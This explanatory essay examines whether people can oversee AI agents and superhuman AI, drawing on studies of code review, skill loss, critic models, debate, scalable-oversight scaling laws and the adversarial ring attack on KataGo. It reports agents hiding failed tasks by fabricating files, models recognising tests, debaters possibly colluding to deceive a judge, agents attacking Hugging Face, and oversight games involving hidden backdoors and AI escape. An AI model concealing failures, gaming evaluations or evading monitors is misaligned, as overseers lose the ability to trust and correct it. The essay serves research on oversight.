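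Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing the defect presumably accounts for part of the difference. If only one task in 100 contained a defect, and five extra minutes of checking per task caught half of the defects, each catch would take almost 17 hours of checking. That much checking would be sensible for a hospital's drug-dosing software but not for a throwaway script.

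### Learning a library with an AI assistant

If programming skill helps people supervise an agent, it matters whether they can learn that skill while using AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone could search the web, and all then took a quiz without AI.

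The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). That is about 15 percent of the available points, although the paper gives 17 percent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is probably the quiz skill closest to supervising an agent. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

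Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they had to resolve more errors. Participants without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Screen recordings also showed large differences within the AI group.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
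| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, so the table doesn't prove that asking such questions would help everyone. It does suggest that people can learn while using AI, since those who only asked about concepts were also among the fastest.

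Two other studies found similarly mixed results. In the puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who put more effort into solving problems themselves improved more, while the number of times they asked for AI help made no detectable difference after accounting for effort and initial ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Users who showed stronger signs of AI-era practice habits tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The study was observational, so the habits may not have caused the slower improvement.

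Shen and Tamkin's trial is the best evidence of the three that AI can reduce learning, because it randomly assigned people to use AI. But it covered about an hour with one library, and participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible. They also never had to review an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since users can delegate a whole task without writing a series of questions. This is plausible, but their trial didn't test it.

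### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper applies Bainbridge's ironies to AI agents and adds a loop that runs through the agents' training:

1. Agents produce more than people can review, so people review it less carefully.
2. People who leave the work to agents lose the skill and judgment needed to review it, or never acquire them.
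3. They therefore approve more faulty work.
4. Developers use those approvals as training data, which rewards agents for whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
5. This output makes people review even less carefully.

Suppose an agent is trained with a reward of 1 when an overseer approves its plan and 0 otherwise, and the overseer approves every sound plan. If an alert overseer approves 20 percent of faulty plans, a faulty plan earns 0.2 on average, which is 0.8 less than a sound one. If a tired overseer approves 80 percent of them, the difference shrinks to 0.2, so training discourages faulty plans only a quarter as much. Even if nobody intends it, training also rewards any way of presenting a faulty plan that makes the overseer more likely to approve it.

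The claim with the most direct evidence is that people approve faulty work, and that less skilled people do so more often. Shen and Tamkin also provide direct evidence that beginners with a new tool can fail to acquire skill. Evidence that people lose existing skills comes mostly from other kinds of work, such as colonoscopy, where the Polish and Norwegian results differ. For agents, this evidence is largely personal accounts, such as that of a user who described their coding skills to Dissanayake and colleagues as "getting rusty".

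There is also little direct evidence that reviewing an agent's work tires people. Dissanayake's participants improved during the session, but they did only six short tasks with feedback, which is much less tiring than months of approvals.

The training loop, in which training on careless approvals makes an agent harder to oversee, has the least support. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite research in which AI models validated users more often than people did, and users preferred the more validating models and trusted them more. This makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that it has happened in any agent. Researchers could test it by training copies of one agent on approvals from either rested or tired reviewers, then comparing how many errors new reviewers catch in each copy's work.

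One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Dissanayake's study provides some evidence for both sides. The improvement between rounds suggests that people can adapt when they see their mistakes, but experience with agents brought no detectable benefit.

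Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools and explanations are necessary, but argue that they will not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust and no interface can fix an exhausting schedule. The research on explanations supports their caution, since explanations mainly helped when they made an answer easy to check. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. They also suggest planting known errors to measure whether reviewers catch them.

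The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers make AI systems follow human intentions more reliably. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences reproduces the weaknesses of the people who give the ratings. Their reply is convincing for systems in use now, but it doesn't settle whether a more reliable agent with a weaker overseer would do more harm overall or less. That depends on how much rarer the agent's failures become.

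### Who noticed the attack of July 2026

Companies that run agents can also be slow to find out what the agents have done. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and employs Mitchell and Ghosh, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage that month.

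OpenAI traced the attack to its agents nine days after it began and four days after the victim made it public. These dates don't show when anyone at either company first noticed something unusual, and a single case can't show how often victims report harm before the agents' owner has identified the source.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

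- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives August 2, 2028, as the new date for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery and lifts.

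People can probably meet some of these requirements. A provider can supply a stop button, and Dissanayake's participants were free to correct the agent's code at any time, but they had difficulty knowing when they needed to. Making people aware of automation bias is also easy, but the experiments with Skitka's students and with AI-trained physicians suggest that this awareness doesn't reliably prevent errors.

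Monitoring for unexpected performance is the hardest requirement to meet. The coding study suggests that people with relevant skills can do it sometimes, but not reliably. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article whose argument is similar to that of Mitchell and colleagues, objects that a law can guarantee overseers the chance to intervene, but not the ability to tell when they should. Article 14 does require providers to enable overseers to understand the system, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

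*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the problem of defining when oversight is effective. One possible test would use planted errors. If an overseer catches all 29 planted errors, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that the overseer catches more than 90 percent of errors of that kind, because someone who catches 90 percent would catch all 29 only about 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹).

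The result would depend heavily on which errors the tester planted. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If two programmers like Dissanayake's checked the same code independently, at least one would catch the refund error about 94 percent of the time, but the error with back-to-back classes only 16 percent of the time.

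## Where the comparison with superhuman AI holds and where it fails

A person overseeing a superhuman AI system has the same three tasks as a plant operator: detecting failures, diagnosing them and recovering from them. Some features of AI systems make these tasks harder than they are in a control room or cockpit, and others make them easier.

| Step | Plant or cockpit | Superhuman AI system | Effect on the AI overseer |
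|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Many failures cause heat, noise or an alarm | A wrong answer can look exactly like a right one | Harder |
| Detection | The operator may have only minutes | Many outputs can wait for review | Easier, unless the system acts at once |
| Diagnosis | Some engineer can usually explain the fault | Perhaps nobody can follow the work | Harder |
| Diagnosis | Nobody can rerun the accident | The overseer can repeat the task, change the input and look inside the system | Easier, while the inside stays readable |
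| Diagnosis | Instruments mislead by accident | The system's training may affect how its failures look | Harder |
| Recovery | Damage is often permanent | The overseer can discard or reverse many outputs | Easier |
| Recovery | Faults often affect one plant or aircraft | Every copy of a model has the same flaw | Harder |

Another AI system can also help the overseer at each step. Whether that makes the job easier overall depends on which failures the helper misses.

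### What makes the overseer's job harder

Engineers who studied Three Mile Island afterwards could explain its misleading instruments. There may be no such expert when an AI does the work better than anyone can. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports an early sign of this problem at OpenAI. Programmers with a median of five years' experience spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code that ChatGPT had written and still overlooked many bugs, partly because they did not know the libraries it used. A better specialist could have filled those gaps, but no specialist does the work better than a superhuman system. Some may still recognize a bad result.

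A wrong answer from an AI also produces no physical sign like the hot drain pipe that the crew at Three Mile Island noticed but explained away. In the silent-defect experiment, evidence of a defect appeared only if a programmer thought of the right test, and those programmers could read the code. People would probably do worse on work they could not follow, but the experiment did not test that.

An AI agent can also fail in a wider range of ways than a plant can. Engineers can list most of the ways a valve can fail, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions in advance, because it chooses its own steps. This is a difference of degree, since plant designers could not foresee everything either. Symptom-based procedures let operators handle unforeseen failures by protecting a few conditions, whatever had failed. An AI agent can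 have similar limits, such as a cap on payment size, but nobody has a short list of conditions that would make a research plan or a legal argument sound.

Copies of one model also fail in the same ways. A patient with an unusual condition will usually find someone who recognizes it if 1,000 doctors each have a different weakness, but if all 1,000 rely on the same model, its weakness affects every such patient. Aviation has had faults shared across many aircraft too, including the A330's speed probes and MCAS. One advantage of sharing a model is that a single report of a flaw can lead to a correction everywhere, provided the correction works.

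The last difference is that training can reward an AI system for failures that look like successes, as in the loop of careless approvals that Mitchell and colleagues described. This has no real precedent in a plant. The relief valve's light at Three Mile Island would have misled any crew in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents that could not complete a task concealed this by reporting unsupported results, substituting other sources or fabricating files. They add that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its failures to those areas. The research shows that agents conceal failures under some conditions, but choosing where to fail in this way is still mostly hypothetical.

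### The Go program that lost to a ring of stones

A superhuman system has already failed in a way its makers did not foresee. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program that beat it.

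The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. It first learned to get KataGo to end the game too early. After Wang and colleagues blocked that strategy and trained the attacker again, it learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. Training this version took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

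The attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched so deeply that each move would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. The attacker did not play well in general, and amateurs could beat it.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 percent for most of a typical lost game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so an overseer who relied on it would have had practically no warning.

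People could nevertheless understand the failure. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied records of the games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by other people. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. An overseer therefore doesn't always need to be as capable as a system to recognize the system's mistakes.

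But recognizing a mistake after someone has pointed it out is easier than detecting it unaided. Players had used and studied KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. An amateur who saw that the ring was in danger would also have had good reason to defer to the program. Suppose one in 10,000 of its moves is a blunder, and an amateur objects to 90 percent of blunders and 5 percent of sound moves. For every 10,000 moves, the amateur would make about 500 mistaken objections and 0.9 correct ones, so only about one objection in 560 would be right. The amateur would need a way to check each objection, such as playing out the position.

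The flaws in Go AIs were harder to fix than to diagnose. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three kinds of fixes against newly trained attackers.

| Repair | Against attacks it had trained on | Against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples of the ring to KataGo's training | The original attacker never won | A new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with deep search |
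| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost a low single-digit percentage of games | A new ring attack won 81% of games with moderate search |
| Building a program on a different type of neural network | Not applicable | Ring attacks still beat it |

Training on examples also left KataGo open to a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. An attacker using this trick won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at a moderate search setting. The variants of the ring looked only subtly different to people and were no harder for them to defend against. People can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring trap, but the repaired programs didn't apply what they had learned to the next variant.

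*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five strong Go programs besides KataGo that lose to ring attacks. An attacking program trained only against KataGo rarely beat two of them, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, but people who understood the idea behind the attack could adapt it to both.

This case can't show how often superhuman systems fail in ordinary use, because the attacker was looking for a weakness and such rings might rarely matter in a normal game. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so the failure was much easier to confirm than an error in medical or political advice would be.

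### Time, reruns and a view of the inside

The Go researchers had advantages that the crew of Air France 447 lacked. The researchers could play the same program thousands of times, change one stone to see what effect it had, and look for the flaw without having to find it before the next move.

An overseer of any AI system has these advantages when the system's output doesn't have to be used immediately. A company can review an AI-written program before running it, test it in isolation on made-up data, and restore the earlier version if it fails. The advantages shrink when an agent sends messages or makes payments while it works. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, in which the British government's AI Security Institute summarizes its own report, describes safeguards that block or reverse suspicious actions, or have the system produce another output. The experts interviewed for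 the report disagreed about whether such safeguards would be enough to prevent harm.

Repeating a task reveals only some errors. If an AI gets a yes-or-no question wrong at random in one run out of ten, three runs will all be wrong only one time in 1,000. If a fixed flaw causes the error, all three runs will be wrong every time, and their agreement will make the answer look more reliable.

Overseers can also look at how a system produced its answer. Wang and colleagues compared activity in KataGo's network on a position with a ring and on one that differed by a single stone. A small part of one layer responded very differently to the two. This helped diagnose the flaw, but they already knew which positions to compare, and nobody had discovered the flaw by examining the network.

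Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers something easier to read. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that this text sometimes leaves out what drove an agent's actions. In those cases the text resembles the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position.

UK AISI's report draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organizations. It finds that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems but identifies more than 20 ways they could get worse. Oversight is already under some pressure because the most advanced models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior. Developers might also adopt designs in which models reason entirely in their internal states. The experts disagreed about whether these designs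 would become dominant, but if they did, overseers would lose one of their best sources of evidence, the models' written reasoning. UK AISI also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely measures many of the properties that oversight depends on.

### AI-written critiques

An AI critic reads a question and an answer and lists possible flaws in the answer. The overseer then judges each one. The hope is that confirming a specific flaw takes less skill than finding it, as the account based on the effort of checking would suggest.

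In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques from a language model help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They trained the model on critiques written by people, then gave reviewers up to eight of its critiques for each summary. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had tried to hide. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with the critiques and 27 percent of the time without them. Assisted reviewers did not seem to accept many more invalid critiques, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of their critiques valid, compared with 73 percent of those from unassisted reviewers.

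The critic also helped people find faults in summaries that the same model had written. Reviewers criticized 54 percent of these summaries without assistance and 78 percent with it, so a model can sometimes identify mistakes in its own output. But Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect a poor answer without being able to state the flaw. Such a critic can help people detect a poor answer but leave them to find the flaw themselves, which they may be unable to do.

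McAleese and colleagues built a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model. Their method had four main steps:

1. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They were supposed to use bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least some of the time.
2. AI critics reviewed the altered code, and the programmers rated the critiques, knowing which bug a good one should mention.
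3. A second model learned to predict these ratings.
4. The critic's training rewarded critiques with high predicted ratings.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than experienced programmers paid to review code. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases, but CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false reports, so their main contribution was to reject those reports.

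In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it flagged a problem and a person reviewed the critique, the person substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged, but picking out answers worth a second look is useful in itself.

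These results come from models that newer ones surpassed long ago, so they are better evidence about the method than about today's critics. They also depended on people who could recognize a correct complaint about a short program or a summary. When failures are rare, an AI critic's false complaints can outnumber its correct ones, as with the amateur watching KataGo. If the critic wrongly criticizes 5 percent of sound answers and only one answer in 10,000 is flawed, almost all of its complaints will be false, and the overseer still has to check them.

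### Debate between two models

Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue for different answers and can attack each other's claims. A judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, because an opponent can expose the flaws in a false argument.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between AI models using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The models argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

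| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the stories scored at least 89 percent on such questions, so debate made up for most of the judges' disadvantage in not seeing the text. Debate also became more reliable as the debaters grew more persuasive, whereas model judges became less accurate when a single adviser grew more persuasive. An overseer who must listen to a persuasive AI seems better off if another AI is trying to refute it.

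The judges could have understood the story, though, if they had been given it. One genuine quotation could settle a question about a character's motives. A judge might not understand a genuine quotation from a proof or an engineering design beyond their ability. The judges also knew that one of the two answers was right, whereas in a real failure both models might argue over the wrong question.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the truth's advantage. In its experiments, a language model tried to persuade people with no opposing model to argue against it. When people were unsure, true and false claims persuaded them equally well. False claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but people gave only 21 percent of their initial answers with at least 90 percent confidence, and 45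 percent of those confident answers were wrong. This agrees with Khan's finding that a single adviser is risky. The experiments don't show that debate fails, because no opposing model was there to expose the false arguments, but they do suggest that protection against such arguments would have to come from that model, since unsure judges provided little.

### A weaker overseer and a stronger system

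Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* how quickly oversight gets worse as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play both the overseer and the system in four games. They rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale, which is used in chess, and compared those ratings with the model's general ability. Their measure of general ability was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model rated 400 points above another there should win about 91 percent of the votes between them.

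| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success against a system 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge would be right 50 percent of the time by guessing at random. On these figures, a much weaker judge would gain almost nothing from the debate.

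The percentages Engels and colleagues report are predictions from lines fitted to the games, not counts of wins. In the code games that models actually played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly succeed more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce faults that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. The models were following instructions to deceive, and no people took part. The results show a plausible danger but do not establish the point at which human oversight would fail.

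They also studied a possible remedy, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. If G and H are the Elo ratings of the overseer and the overseen system at the task, the overseer succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A chain of overseers works only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the task. If overseers have a 600-point advantage at the task when the models are equally capable, a single step succeeds 76 percent of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 91 percent of the time, so both succeed 83 percent of the time. If neither side has an advantage, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps only 6 percent. Adding steps therefore helps when checking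 is much easier than deceiving, but can otherwise reduce the chance of success.

### When the helper misses the same flaws

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 flawed answers. A person misses 400 of them and an AI helper misses 200. If their misses are independent, the helper also misses one-fifth of the 400 that the person missed, so both miss the same 80 answers.

The misses are unlikely to be independent if the helper learned from much the same material as the system it checks, or if the person learned from the helper. Suppose 100 of the flaws are of a kind that neither can recognize. The person's other 300 misses and the helper's other 100 are then among the remaining 900 flaws. If those misses are independent, both miss 900 × (300/900) × (100/900), or about 33, of the 900, which brings the total to about 133.

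| Flaws that neither can recognize | Missed by the person | Missed by the helper | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 80 |
| 100 | 400 | 200 | 133 |
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The person and the helper each perform equally well in every row, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0 to 0.27 and then to 0.61, which multiplies the number of undetected flaws by two and a half.

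Adding more helpers does little about a weakness they all share. If the helpers missed flaws independently, a second helper as good as the first would reduce the 80 flaws to 16. If there were 100 flaws that none of them could recognize, the second helper would reduce the 133 flaws to about 104, and no number of similar helpers could get below 100.

A test with planted errors could hide the problem. People can plant only errors they know about, so they will tend to leave out flaws that nobody recognizes. If they plant only errors like the other 900, the person and the helper together will miss about 3.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 13.3 percent of all 1,000 flaws.

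Go programs with different designs can share a weakness. If an overseer had used another leading Go program to check whether KataGo's ring was safe, that program might well have wrongly rated it safe too. A debate between two copies of KataGo probably wouldn't have exposed the danger either, because neither copy would have rated it highly enough to raise it.

But an AI did find the flaw. The attacker began as a randomly initialized network instead of a copy of KataGo's, and its training rewarded it for beating KataGo. Its estimates of who was winning were also less confident than KataGo's and changed more slowly. This suggests that a helper should be trained differently from the system it checks and rewarded for finding failures. Such a reward is harder to set up for general AI systems, where no final score shows whether the helper has really found a failure.

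Language models may not share weaknesses to the same degree as Go programs. Saunders' critic helped people find faults in summaries written by the same model, so even a copy can catch some of the original's errors. Developers could estimate how much models' weaknesses overlap by giving several models answers whose flaws people discovered only later, and counting how often the models miss the same flaws. That sample would leave out flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

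### Old difficulty, new problem or deception

People who accept all these differences can still draw different conclusions from them.

Mitchell and colleagues think that Bainbridge's problem has returned in a worse form. Her operators could practice running the plant by hand, but practice can't enable an overseer to do superhuman work and can only preserve lesser skills. The overseer also can't treat disagreement with the system as a sign of failure, sees few failures to learn from, and may not be able to tell a good explanation from a persuasive one. If the helpers have the same blind spots, adding them may increase the overseer's confidence more than the chance of catching a failure. The argument is strongest for a person who has to approve an agent's work as it arrives, and weaker when there is time to investigate. The Go case also counts against the assumption that people can't recognize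 a superhuman system's failures.

Supporters of assisted oversight can reply that Bainbridge's operator faced a fixed set of instruments and a deadline, while an overseer of AI can hold back the output, run thousands of trials and have other programs look for weaknesses before anyone relies on the system. The overseer would need to understand only the last step of the argument against the work, such as a refund that the code ignores or a ring of stones that the opponent can capture. The programs that look for weaknesses should also improve along with the systems they check. The experiments with critics and the discovery of KataGo's flaw support this view. But the approach works only if important failures can be demonstrated in a way a person can follow, and if one of the programs finds them. Both conditions could fail for a plan whose harm appears only years later, and the predictions by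 Engels and colleagues suggest that the overseer's advantage could disappear if the system gets too far ahead.

On a third view, the comparison is misleading because the main danger from superhuman AI is deception. The machines in accident records and automation experiments behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so a long run without failures is evidence that they are reliable. But an AI system that always recognizes tests, and behaves badly only in real use, would pass 50 tests out of 50, just as a safe system would. Training overseers to understand malfunctions would do little to solve this problem. They would need tests that the system can't distinguish from real use, or a way of inspecting it that does not depend on its cooperation.

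However, the system would have to recognize tests very reliably to make testing worthless. If it failed to recognize one test in ten and behaved badly each time, its chance of passing all 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5 percent. Deception could also defeat the helpers. Engels and colleagues note that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. In the example of 1,000 flaws, a helper that cooperated with the system would miss exactly the flaws the system was hiding, even if it was good at catching other errors.

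Reports of agents concealing failures and models recognizing tests make it reasonable to take the danger of deception seriously, but they do not show that it is greater than the danger of ordinary malfunction. KataGo misjudged the ring without deceiving anyone, and the people who had relied on the program for years did not know its estimate was wrong.
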